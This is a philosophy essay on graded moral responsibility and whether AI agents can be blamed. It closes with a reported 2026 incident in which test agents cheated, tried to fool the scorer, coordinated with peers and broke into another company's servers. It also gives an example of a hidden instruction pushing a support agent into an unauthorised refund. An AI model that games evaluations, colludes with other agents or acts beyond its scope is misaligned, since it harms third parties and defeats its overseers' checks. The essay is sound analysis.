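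A hidden line of the kind epistemicists believe in would not be enough to defend the traditional picture. Sider says that even if losing one hair makes a man bald, he has no more reason to mourn that hair than the one he lost the day before. Similarly, even if keeper 412 is the last full moral agent among the sluice keepers, that does not mean she deserves much more blame than keeper 411.

Sider allows that human institutions often have to draw arbitrary lines. A college admissions office, for example, has limited information and a limited number of places. God has neither limitation, so cannot justify an arbitrary line in this way. Courts also have limited information, which is partly why a fixed age of criminal responsibility is tolerable. But someone who believes in a real moral threshold, rather than just a useful legal one, cannot appeal to limited information, because the question is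 what an agent deserves given all the facts.

Sider also considers the biblical parable of the vineyard, in which a landowner pays a full day's wage to men who worked for one hour. He wrongs nobody, since the other workers receive what they agreed to. By analogy, Goofus may have no grounds for complaint if he gets what he deserves and Gallant gets a gift. Sider replies that a landowner has limited funds, and that it is much harder to defend rescuing one person from agony on a whim while abandoning another who is almost exactly like him.

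How much this matters for moral agency depends on what happens at the line. Let x again be how well an agent meets the conditions, from 0 to 1, and let the threshold be 0.4. If responsibility jumps from 0 to 1 there, an agent at 0.39 escapes all blame while an agent at 0.41 is open to full blame, and they are in the position of Goofus and Gallant. But responsibility could instead start from nothing at the threshold and rise steadily:

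R(x) = (x − 0.4)/0.6 for x from 0.4 to 1.

The agent at 0.41 would then be responsible to a degree of about 0.02, hardly more than her neighbour. Sider's argument is a serious objection to the narrow reading of the 2022 argument, on which an agent becomes open to full blame all at once. It is only a weak objection to the wide reading, even if that reading includes a threshold.

A defender of the narrow reading might reply that the unfair pairs are rare because few adults come near the line. Sider rejects this kind of reply in his own case, because every moral quality people actually encounter is "quite clearly a smear". For moral agency, growing children pass through the whole range, and engineers could in principle build an artificial agent at any point on it.

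### A lower threshold for machines

Floridi and Sanders (2004) avoid asking where full moral agency begins by requiring far less of a moral agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they define an agent as something that can respond to its surroundings, change its own state without an outside stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes. They call an agent moral if its actions can be good or evil, and they do not require free will, mental states or responsibility. Animals and organisations can therefore be moral agents too.

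The artificial agent at the sluice could easily qualify. It might open the gate when the river rises, close it at a set hour without any signal, and revise its own settings after each flood. Floridi and Sanders use "threshold" to mean something else, the limit that separates good conduct from evil. If the limit were that no animal may drown, the agent would be good as long as all its actions stayed within that limit and evil if even one did not, but it would still not be to blame for the sheep.

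This gives engineers a way to evaluate a machine's conduct without a theory of its mind. However, it doesn't locate the beginning of moral agency in the sense of being able to deserve praise or blame, because Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate that from the evaluation of conduct. It also doesn't draw a fixed line between agents and other systems, because whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The sluice controller may seem to change its rules to someone who watches only the gate, but a programmer who reads the code may see one unchanging rule for adjusting settings.

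In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) objects that Floridi and Sanders lower the threshold for moral agency and so give up the common conviction that human beings have a special relation to morality. He also doubts that their criteria escape a human point of view, as they intend, because people decide what to treat as a system. His deeper complaint is that both they and the philosophers they criticise, who look for free will and consciousness, assume that one must first find out what an agent is really like inside.

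Coeckelbergh proposes judging moral agency by appearances. He argues that people never observe one another's minds directly, yet they praise and blame each other based on how others look and behave. If a robot appeared to be a free and thoughtful moral agent, people would be justified in treating it as "virtually" responsible, to the degree that it appeared to be one. Any blame or punishment should be virtual too. In 2009, he thought that no existing robot met this standard and that people should blame users and designers when something went wrong.

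Coeckelbergh's proposal to go by appearances allows for degrees, but appearances change as gradually as abilities do, so the sorites argument applies to them as well. Designers can also manipulate appearances. Coeckelbergh imagines robots that look unhappy when people scold them, but a more convincing unhappy face would not make a robot more to blame. In *R v Campbell*, the killer's brain damage came to light only on appeal, and it gave people a reason to blame him less, however he had appeared to them before. Coeckelbergh could count the medical evidence as another appearance, but then going by appearances would be little different from finding out what an agent is like inside.

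## Should responsibility be settled by a formula or by rules of thumb?

Constantinescu and colleagues proposed rules of thumb because they found it impossible to give a formula. However, computer scientists have published formulas for degrees of responsibility since at least 2004, and new ones for AI agents appeared in 2026. None of these formulas settles where moral agency begins, but some work well for narrower tasks, such as calculating how much each of two vehicles contributed to a crash.

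### How close an act came to being decisive

One influential formula comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. A simple test of causation asks whether an outcome would have happened without a particular act. This test goes wrong in a landslide. If 11 people vote and a candidate wins 11–0, she would have won without any one of those votes, so the test implies that nobody's vote caused her victory. Chockler and Halpern instead ask how many other things would have to change before a given vote became decisive. If k is the smallest number of changes, the voter's degree of responsibility is

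1/(k + 1).

In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters scores 1, while the five who voted for the loser score 0. The scores don't divide up a fixed total, since those of the six winning voters add up to 6.

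The formula is less convincing in other cases. It assigns a degree of responsibility of 1 to the only voter in a 1–0 election and also to each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although each of those winning voters can fairly say that 99 others helped produce the result.

Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge separately, with a measure they call blame. An agent's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility she should have expected before acting, given what she believed or ought to have believed. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

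By these definitions, a child who pokes at a gun's trigger and kills his father scores 1 for responsibility and perhaps 0 for blame. Most people would say the child is not morally responsible at all. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what the formula measures. Their measure of responsibility is a graded version of the causation condition, and their measure of blame adds part of the knowledge condition.

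### What it would have cost to act otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include alternatives and their costs. They compare what the agent did with something else she could have done:

degree of blameworthiness = d × (N − c)/N.

Here d is how much more likely the bad outcome was given what she did than it would have been under the alternative. The term c is the extra cost to her of the alternative, or 0 if the alternative was no more costly. Whoever applies the formula chooses the number N, which must be larger than the cost of any available act. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest result is used.

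In one of their examples, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If she pulls it, five of them will die anyway, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 chance of dying. She does nothing. She is not blameworthy for the five deaths, because nothing she could have done would have prevented them. For the sixth, d is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Now add a cost that is not in the original example. Suppose the lever is so stiff that pulling it would tear a muscle in her shoulder, which counts as 10 units, while doing nothing costs 0. The result then depends heavily on N:

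| N | Fraction left after allowing for cost | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/11 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 9/10 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 99/100 | 0.79 |

The smaller N is, the more the torn muscle excuses the woman, from hardly at all to almost completely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. The formula doesn't settle how much a torn muscle should excuse, but two people who disagree about the woman can use it to find out whether they disagree about that or about the facts.

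The formula also has trouble with groups. Suppose all ten marksmen have live bullets, and each is certain that the other nine will fire and hit. No marksman makes the prisoner's death more likely, so d is 0 for each and, by the formula, none is blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would answer that the squad as a whole is highly blameworthy, but they leave open how to divide the blame among its members.

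Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible in such a case. His formula adds a second quantity to d. This quantity is how much the act raised the chance that this agent would be a cause of the outcome, and he multiplies it by a weight, α, whose value he leaves open. For each marksman, d is 0 and the second quantity is 1, so the degree of responsibility is α, a number that whoever applies the formula has to choose.

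### Formulas for AI agents

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies a similar measure, with its own discount for cost, to decisions that a person and an AI system make together. Other recent work uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a joint result by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could have joined.

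Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of two autonomous vehicles that meet at a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. The first vehicle would have had a 0.8 chance of stopping if it had braked, and the second only a 0.4 chance. The chance of a crash was therefore:

- 0.12 if both braked, since both would have to skid (0.2 × 0.6);
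- 0.6 if only the second braked;
- 0.2 if only the first braked;
- 1 if neither did.

The first vehicle's failure to brake adds 0.48 to the risk if the second brakes (0.6 − 0.12) and 0.8 if it does not (1 − 0.2). The first vehicle's degree of responsibility is the average of these, 0.64. The same calculation for the second vehicle gives the average of 0.08 and 0.4, or 0.24. The first is more responsible because its braking would have reduced the risk more. The two degrees add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because a risk of 0.12 would have remained even if both had braked.

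In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for a failure among the steps that a single AI agent took. In his example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the decision before it, though an engineer might blame that step. Shah's software reruns the agent many times from each step onwards and records how often the failure happens again.

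He also tested the method on artificial cases with known answers. In one, a failure required two steps to both go wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. The method gave the two steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third roughly 0, where the correct total was 0.91.

### Who gets a score at all?

Before any of these formulas can be applied, someone must decide what can receive a score. Chockler and Halpern's formula applies to anything that can be a cause. If a rusted chain snaps, a sluice gate falls open and sheep drown, the chain scores 1 for their deaths. Mu and Najib begin with a list of agents and state that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents always have choices.

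Beckers comes closest to the freedom condition, but he assumes that an agent controls its actions and does not test whether it does. For current AI systems, he suggests that any action can count as under the AI's control if it results from the program running correctly. The artificial agent at the sluice would have control in this sense as long as its software worked. Philosophers dispute whether that kind of control could make it deserve blame.

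*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) does identify a threshold, using a mathematical model of groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. It proves that, within this model, once the AI agents are autonomous enough, no scheme for assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four requirements at once. These include allocating all the responsibility and giving no individual a larger share than that individual could foresee. An AI system could be well past this threshold without being a moral agent. The paper's definition of an agent is broad enough to include a simple program that follows fixed rules.

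Other researchers have tried to define agency itself. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades it by how a system generates actions, models their outcomes and adapts. But *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the same system can count as the source of its actions under one reasonable choice of variables but not under another. This resembles the difficulty with Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction. Even a precise formula for agency would depend on a choice of variables that the formula does not determine, and it would not be enough to establish moral agency, which has further requirements.

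### Combining four scores

Even if someone solved this problem and could also score an agent from 0 to 1 on each of the four conditions, a formula would still have to combine the scores. For example, agent A might score 0.9 for causation, 0.3 for freedom, 0.9 for knowledge and 0.8 for deliberation, while agent B scores 0.6 for each.

| Way of combining | Agent A | Agent B | More responsible | Who reaches a cut-off of 0.5 |
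|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.725 | 0.6 | A | Both |
| Lowest score | 0.3 | 0.6 | B | B only |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.13 | A | Neither |

Averaging the scores allows excellent knowledge to make up for a lack of freedom, which has already proved to be a mistake for an agent with no freedom at all. Using the lowest score or the product gives the right result for that agent, but the two methods rank the agents here in opposite orders.

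Both methods have a drawback. If only the lowest score counts, lowering A's knowledge from 0.9 to 0.4 would not reduce its responsibility, although ignorance usually excuses to some extent. If the scores are multiplied, the result depends on how many conditions there are. An agent with 0.9 on all four gets 0.66. If a philosopher split the knowledge condition into knowledge of the facts and knowledge of the likely results, and the agent had 0.9 for both, its degree of responsibility would drop to 0.59 although nothing about the agent had changed.

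The scores are also hard to interpret. Averaging them makes sense only if the step from 0.3 to 0.6 is as large as the step from 0.6 to 0.9, and using the lowest score makes sense only if 0.6 for freedom is as good as 0.6 for knowledge. It is unclear what would make either assumption true.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) uses a formula. Its test scores an AI system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then takes the plain average. This can rate a system that anticipates nothing as more like an intentional actor than one with some foresight. An average of 3.0 puts a system in the second-highest of five levels. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2 and reaches that level, while one that scores 2 on foresight and 3 on everything else averages 2.8 and does not.

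The ranking would be perverse as a measure of blame, but it may be acceptable for deciding how closely people should supervise a system, which is Chiappetta and Mahari's purpose. A persistent machine with no foresight probably needs close supervision. They also call their cut-offs provisional and recommend looking at the separate scores.

### Why judgement might be better than a formula

Aristotle would not have expected a formula to work. In Book 1, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows. He thinks it equally foolish to demand strict proofs from an orator and to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. In Book 2, chapter 2, he compares conduct with medicine and navigation, where general accounts are rough and people have to consider what suits the occasion.

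These passages are a warning against false precision, such as calling someone 0.72 responsible. They do not show that a formula must fail, because a subject can allow more precision than people once thought. Medicine, for example, now has formulas for doses that it lacked in Aristotle's time.

John McDowell gives a stronger argument in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He claims that nobody could write down everything a virtuous person knows about how to act. Suppose a manual tells sluice keepers never to open the gate while there are animals in the field. One night a keeper has to open it or let a row of houses flood. The manual's writer adds an exception for houses, but on another night the houses are empty and the field holds the village's last herd. McDowell thinks that however subtle the rules became, applying them mechanically would eventually seem wrong in some case, even to the person who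 wrote them.

McDowell, drawing on Wittgenstein, argues that moral judgement can be consistent without a formula, so a keeper who follows none isn't necessarily just reacting to each case. Even someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 relies on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, because any written rule for the series would itself need interpreting. Arithmetic can be consistent on this basis, and McDowell thinks moral judgement can be too.

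But the comparison with arithmetic also weakens his case against formulas. People rely on a shared sense of how to add, yet a calculator adds better than most of them. A moral formula could likewise be imperfect and still do better than most of its users. McDowell's claim is about the judgement of a virtuous person, and few investigators or jurors are that wise.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to lists of conditions. In a 1949 essay, he argued that concepts such as contract and responsibility are defeasible, meaning that they apply in standard conditions unless something defeats them. A lawyer explaining what a contract is can list an offer and an acceptance, but must then add "unless" and mention fraud, threats, insanity and other defences. Hart thought that "voluntary" works in the same way, ruling out a mixed collection of excuses rather than naming an ingredient that all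 voluntary acts share. Aristotle's method fits this view, since he explains voluntary action by describing what makes an action involuntary.

When Hart collected his papers in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he left the essay out because he no longer thought its main claims were defensible. Peter Geach and George Pitcher had criticised his view that saying "he did it" ascribes responsibility rather than describes what happened. Their criticism does not undermine his narrower point about exceptions. If the list of possible excuses is open-ended, a formula that includes every known excuse may still fail in the next case.

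Hart's approach suits adults better than machines. It is reasonable to presume that a sluice keeper is responsible for opening the gate, and then look for an excuse, because people already know that normal adults have the necessary abilities. Nobody is entitled to presume this about an artificial agent, so anyone who claims that it is responsible would first have to show that it has those abilities. A list of conditions is more useful for this than a list of excuses.

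### How rules of thumb go wrong

Rules of thumb can fail too. In "Moral Heuristics" (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people rely on moral shortcuts that usually work but sometimes go badly wrong. In one study he cites, people chose between two airbags. With the first, drivers in serious accidents had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, they had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance of being killed by the airbag itself. Most people chose the first, although it was almost twice as dangerous. Sunstein suggests that they misapplied a sensible rule against betrayal to a device meant to protect them.

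Similar mistakes are likely with responsibility. "Blame whoever did the harmful thing" is usually a good rule, but it picks out the wrong step in Shah's refund example. Sunstein admits that moral mistakes are harder to prove than factual ones. Someone who minds dying from an airbag more than dying from a steering wheel, for example, may simply have unusual priorities.

People who use judgement also disagree with one another. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported an experiment in which 50 US federal judges received the same files and chose a sentence for each defendant. In an extortion case, one judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while another chose three years and no fine. Judges also consider deterrence and public safety, so not all of this difference was about how responsible the defendant was. Still, a defendant given the 20-year sentence would have good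 reason to prefer a formula.

The best evidence for formulas comes from a 1979 article by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, which reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with very simple calculations. In one, a University of Oregon committee rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and teachers later rated how well the same students had done. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the committee's ratings correlated with the teachers' at only 0.19. An equally weighted sum of each applicant's marks, test scores and college quality correlated at 0.48. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which information matters but bad at combining it.

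This seems to apply to the four conditions. Philosophers could choose the conditions, investigators could score each one, and simple arithmetic could combine the scores. But Dawes could show that the formula beat the committee only because he had the teachers' later ratings to compare them with. There is no similar measure of how responsible the sluice keeper was. A formula could be tested against the opinions of a panel, but that would only show how closely it agreed with the people it was meant to improve on.

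Part of Dawes's result might carry over anyway. A formula that imitated the Oregon committee's decisions did slightly better than the committee, at 0.25, probably because it weighed the same facts the same way every time and the committee did not. If investigators' judgements about responsibility also vary randomly, for example because investigators are harsher when tired, removing that variation should improve the judgements even if nobody can measure the improvement.

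It is hard to know which variation is random. Suppose an investigator usually treats an employer's threats as a weak excuse, but treats a threat to a keeper with a sick child as a strong one. This exception would count as noise in a formula based on her past decisions. McDowell would say she had noticed something that mattered. In Oregon, the later ratings could show whether such exceptions were wise. Without an independent measure, one has to assess her reasons, which again requires judgement. Dawes therefore gives a good reason to want consistent judgements of responsibility, but not to think that a consistent formula would be correct.

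### A points system in use

American courts already use arithmetic to grade the culpability of one kind of artificial entity, the organisation. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which date from 1991, a convicted company's culpability score starts at 5 points. The court adds points if, for example, senior managers took part in the crime, or the company had a record of similar misconduct or obstructed the investigation. The court subtracts points for an effective programme to prevent crime, or for reporting the offence, cooperating and accepting responsibility.

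Suppose a company with 300 employees has committed fraud, and a senior manager took part. For a company of this size, the manager's involvement adds 3 points, raising the score from 5 to 8. The company did not report itself, but it cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, which lowers the score by 2 to 6. At a score of 6, the court multiplies the base fine by between 1.2 and 2.4, so a base fine of $1 million gives a range of $1.2 million to $2.4 million. If the company had also reported the fraud promptly, its score would have dropped by 5 instead of 2, to 3, and the range would be $600,000 to $1.2 million.

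The guidelines make it easy to see why two companies receive different fines, but they are a method for setting fines more than a measure of responsibility. The score combines how culpable a company was at the time of the crime with how it behaved afterwards. Confessing to a fraud lowers a company's fine, which gives other companies a reason to confess, but it does not make the company any less responsible for the fraud. The guidelines also do not address the question of the threshold, because the court calculates a score only after a company has been convicted or has pleaded guilty.

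It also leaves room for judgement. The court chooses a fine within the range, and the federal guidelines have been advisory since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A judge must still consider the calculated range but can depart from it for good reasons, so the formula is now, in effect, a rule of thumb.

### What a graded flowchart would need

Constantinescu and colleagues recommend rules of thumb, but their yes-or-no flowchart is a strict formula, with no indication of when a user should overrule it. The flowchart leaves out both ideas in the paragraph just before it: that responsibility has degrees and that the conditions are guides to judgement.

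A graded version would first need a scale for each condition. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating the ethical behaviour of AI agents, shows one way to build such a scale. It divides each broad topic into four or five criteria and scores each criterion 0 if the desired behaviour is absent, 1 if it is partial or unclear and 2 if it is consistent. For the keeper's knowledge, the criteria might be whether she knew about the sheep, knew how far the water would reach, checked the field and understood the warning signs. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 1 would give her 4 out of 8, which the framework converts to 5 out of 10.

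The questions could even stay yes-or-no if there were more of them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when AI systems cause harm, turns a psychological theory of blame into yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to estimate degrees of fault.

Responsibility can be graded without numbers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) grades the people behind an AI system by the ordered categories of American criminal law. Causing harm on purpose is worst, followed by causing it knowingly, then recklessly, then negligently. An investigator can judge a reckless person more culpable than a negligent one without deciding whether she is twice as culpable.

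The test would also need two scores for each question, one for the agent's general abilities and one for the particular occasion. A keeper at gunpoint and a machine that can never act freely would both score low on freedom, but the keeper has an excuse, while the machine may be exempt from blame. On the narrow reading of the 2022 argument, only scores for the occasion could lower an agent's degree of responsibility, and an agent that fell short in its general abilities would not be assigned a degree at all.

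The scores must also be combined. Shah's practice of testing a method on cases with known answers helps here, even though responsibility has no independent measure, because some cases are clear enough to serve as tests. A newborn baby is not responsible for anything, a keeper whose gate fell open by itself is not responsible for the sheep, and a keeper who drowned them for revenge is fully responsible. Averaging the scores gives the wrong answer in the case of the gate, while taking the lowest score or the product gives the right one. We can therefore use clear cases to rule out bad formulas, but not to choose between the remaining ones, which give different results only in unclear cases such as agents A and B.

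For this reason, a graded test would work better if it worked like the current US guidelines rather than the flowchart. An investigator would grade each condition separately, using a few broad levels, and a complete failure on any condition would rule out responsibility. She would then judge the case as a whole and write down her reasons, so others could check whether she had treated similar cases alike.

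## Do today's AI agents meet the conditions, even in part?

Constantinescu and colleagues judged that the app advising Adam met none of the four conditions, and thought the same might well be true of autonomous AI systems. Some of their reasons apply to any machine that people design and train, but others apply only to a system that gives advice and leaves the action to someone else. The AI agents of 2026 write and run programs, and can work for long periods with little supervision. An incident from July 2026 helps to separate the two kinds of reasons, because investigators could read what the agents wrote as they decided what to do.

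### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, which nobody had intended, and agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. In the process they discovered one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them went on to use an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.)

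Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours, agents found a cheat that would work on any task. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found each answer, so they spent the next few days looking for a way to fool it. They hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its servers on 11 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

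METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks. They joined in because they thought the research into cheating would be widely useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

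Part of the dispute is whether words such as "believed" and "recognised" literally apply to an AI agent, but it is hard to describe what happened without them.

### Causation

Adam's app only suggests what to do about his father, and Adam then tells the doctors whether to intervene. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that Adam causes the outcome, even if the advice made him more likely to choose as he did. This reasoning depends on the app being an adviser, whereas the July agents acted on Hugging Face without a person deciding, as Adam did, whether to go ahead.

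Their other reason, which applies more widely, is that Adam decided to use the app and set the purpose it served, so the app was at most an instrument in a chain of causes that people had begun. OpenAI likewise launched the July agents and gave them the goal of passing the test. If an agent must set its own ultimate purpose to cause something in the required sense, these agents fail too.

That seems too strict. Suppose a company tells a saleswoman to win a contract, and she bribes an official. The company set the purpose, but the bribery began with her. Similarly, OpenAI asked for a passed test, and the agents came up with the attack on another company. One could reply that the saleswoman took on her employer's goal for the sake of goals of her own, such as paying her rent, and that an AI agent may have no goals of its own. But the causation condition, as Constantinescu and colleagues word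 it, requires only that an agent bring about the outcome through something it started and controlled. As a group, the July agents have a strong claim to have done that. (Whether people at OpenAI are also to blame is a separate question.)

The claim is weaker for most of the individual agents. A few made the discoveries that let the others in, and hundreds joined later. If one of the later agents had stayed out, the break-in would almost certainly have happened anyway. It is also unclear what counts as one agent. The 1,200 were separate runs of a much smaller number of models, and many of the runs ended within days. An investigator could assess a single run, the model behind it, or the whole group on the message board, and reach a different answer each time.

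The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes describing such differences by giving each AI system a profile with several dimensions: how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how far it can affect the world directly, how well it plans over long periods, and whether it can act for reasons. Adam's app has almost no direct effect on the world, while the July agents had a large one and pursued their plans for days. Dung's key premise is that a system may have a lot of one of these abilities and little of another.

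This makes systems easier to compare, but scoring high on a profile does not make a system morally responsible. A system that plans very well but never acts for reasons might deserve no blame.

### Freedom

Constantinescu and colleagues also deny that the app is free, because it cannot choose its own goals or rules for action. They compare a voter who chooses a candidate after reading an article praising him with a voter who chooses him because someone has threatened to kill her if she does not. They think the app is more like the threatened voter, since its training data and Adam's stated preferences determine what it can suggest. Only a personalised adviser is tied to one user's preferences, but every AI agent has been trained, so that part of the argument would apply to all of them.

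Training is closer to manipulation than to a threat. A threat makes the voter act against what she wants, whereas training shapes what a system pursues. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) develops the comparison with manipulation.

Courtenage distinguishes limiting a person's options from controlling how he chooses. Suppose X secretly blocks all of Y's options except those that hurt Z. Y may still be responsible if he picks one he really wants to pick. But if X plants beliefs and desires in Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of sparing Z, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks designers control machines in the second way, because people design a machine to be sure that it will pursue their goal, and they can be sure only if they determine how it chooses.

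Courtenage considers two ways a machine might escape its design. It might choose at random, but then it would not intend the result, and its design would have made it follow the random number. Or it might rewrite its own program, but its original design would guide the rewriting. People design companies too, yet Courtenage thinks companies can be responsible, because their human members have wills that no company charter created.

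The argument assumes that a choice is not free if other people supplied the beliefs and desires behind it. But parents and teachers supply many of a child's beliefs and desires, and she can still grow up to be responsible. Courtenage partly accepts this objection. He allows that influence might remove freedom only above some threshold, which he does not specify, and that a sufficiently general design might fall below it. His example is a robot designed only to make people happy by being happy itself, which has to learn how to do this from happy people.

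The July agents are at least nearer to this robot than to Courtenage's example of a tightly designed machine, which can only sort faces into categories. A language model learns from a vast range of text, takes instructions in ordinary language and works out the steps for itself. OpenAI's design also failed to give the company the assurance that Courtenage thinks design is meant to provide. But a design can fail without making the agent any freer.

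Applying Courtenage's test requires knowing where the agents' determination to pass came from. If training had instilled it, he could say that the agents were still controlled by their design when they defied their designers. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, because its agreement with OpenAI left that question out.

We have better evidence about the pressure agents faced at the time. Some agents acted as recruiters, urging others to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing the test. One recruiter told its target that its score was already worthless and that the experiment could save hundreds of others. This is pressure, but much weaker than a threat of death, and the agent that refused to join the attack shows that refusing was possible. So if the July agents lacked freedom, it was probably because of how people had made them rather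 than anything that happened on the message board.

### Knowledge

The app has little information about Adam's father beyond what Adam tells it. Constantinescu and colleagues point out that a human adviser could draw on her own life to think of questions that nobody had told her to ask. They conclude that the app falls short of what a moral agent in its position could reasonably be expected to know.

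An agent that can act is much less dependent on its user. The July agents read the published paper about ExploitGym, ran experiments and pooled their results. They still lacked the kind of personal history that might help someone understand a dying man's wishes. But it takes little experience of life to know that a server belongs to another company and that a software test does not entitle anyone to break into it.

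METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to fool, so their original cheat would have worked without the attack on Hugging Face. Their ignorance of this particular circumstance does not excuse the attack, just as a burglar who breaks into an office to steal a document is no less to blame if the document is somewhere else.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, raises a deeper doubt about whether a language model can know anything in the relevant sense. When a woman sees a dog in a yard, her thought is about the dog and means something to her. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They learn statistical patterns in text and produce their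 output by sampling, or drawing each piece of text at random from weighted options. In his view, the output means something to users but nothing to the model. Keshet holds that responsibility requires committing oneself to an action and regarding it as one's own, and that a system can do neither if nothing has meaning for it.

Functionalists reply that a state counts as a belief because of what it does, such as responding to evidence and guiding action. On this view, a system with the right organisation has beliefs. Keshet answers that the right behaviour does not show that anything has meaning for the system. This is true, but nobody can directly observe that words have meaning for another person either. His case therefore depends heavily on his description of how the models work.

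Part of that description does not fit current agents. Keshet says that sampling plays no role in training, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and rewards strengthen whatever led to success. This doesn't prove that anything has meaning for the model, but it does mean that the model has learned more than which words tend to follow which. The July agents could also correct themselves, which a thermometer cannot do. Some found records of their actions that they could edit, then worked out that these were not the records a scorer would rely on.

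A related doubt is whether a being without feelings could have moral knowledge. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that it could. Such a being would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. People understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, for example, without knowing what it is like to be one. Lacking the experience might matter a good deal when advising Adam, but it matters less for recognising a break-in.

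### Deliberation

Constantinescu and colleagues say that the app cannot deliberate morally, because it lacks moral experience, a moral personality and practical wisdom. This objection applies in full to agents that act, since it doesn't depend on the app being an adviser.

Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) argue in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?* that a robot could behave virtuously without being virtuous. Suppose a child is in the path of a car. A passer-by could push her clear on purpose, or a stone rolling down a hillside could knock her clear by accident. A robot with the general instruction to protect children might work out for itself that it should push her. Constantinescu and Crisp accept that the robot would be more like the passer-by than the stone, but they don't think it would be virtuous, because a virtuous person's reasons have become part of who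 she is, whereas the robot calculates an answer from its training data. They compare rewarding a machine during training to rewarding a dog. They leave open whether an AI system might be virtuous in the distant future.

One argument against attributing virtue to AI agents rests on the premise that virtue depends on an agent's inner workings as well as its behavior. Some researchers reply that this standard is too demanding and too closely modeled on humans. On the question of blame, a better reply is that responsibility requires less than virtue does. A swindler who robs elderly people has no practical wisdom, but he is still fully to blame. An AI agent might likewise deserve blame without being capable of virtue.

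The argument is stronger against praise. The LessWrong commenter wanted to know the name of the agent that refused to join the attack, so that people could honour and remember "virtuous agents". Constantinescu and Crisp could fairly answer that one refusal does not show that the agent has a firm character, since nobody knows what it would have done the next day.

Semler sets a standard that is easier to meet. She argues that a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why things are wrong, and that none of these requires consciousness. She illustrates responding to moral reasons with a man called Aleks, whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. He has to notice that the injury matters morally, count it as a reason against that route, and be able to choose another because of it.

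The July agents seem to have noticed that the attack was wrong, but it is less clear that they counted this as a reason against joining. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, some perhaps only briefly. If an agent's remarks about ethics never change what it does, they may be just a habit of speech.

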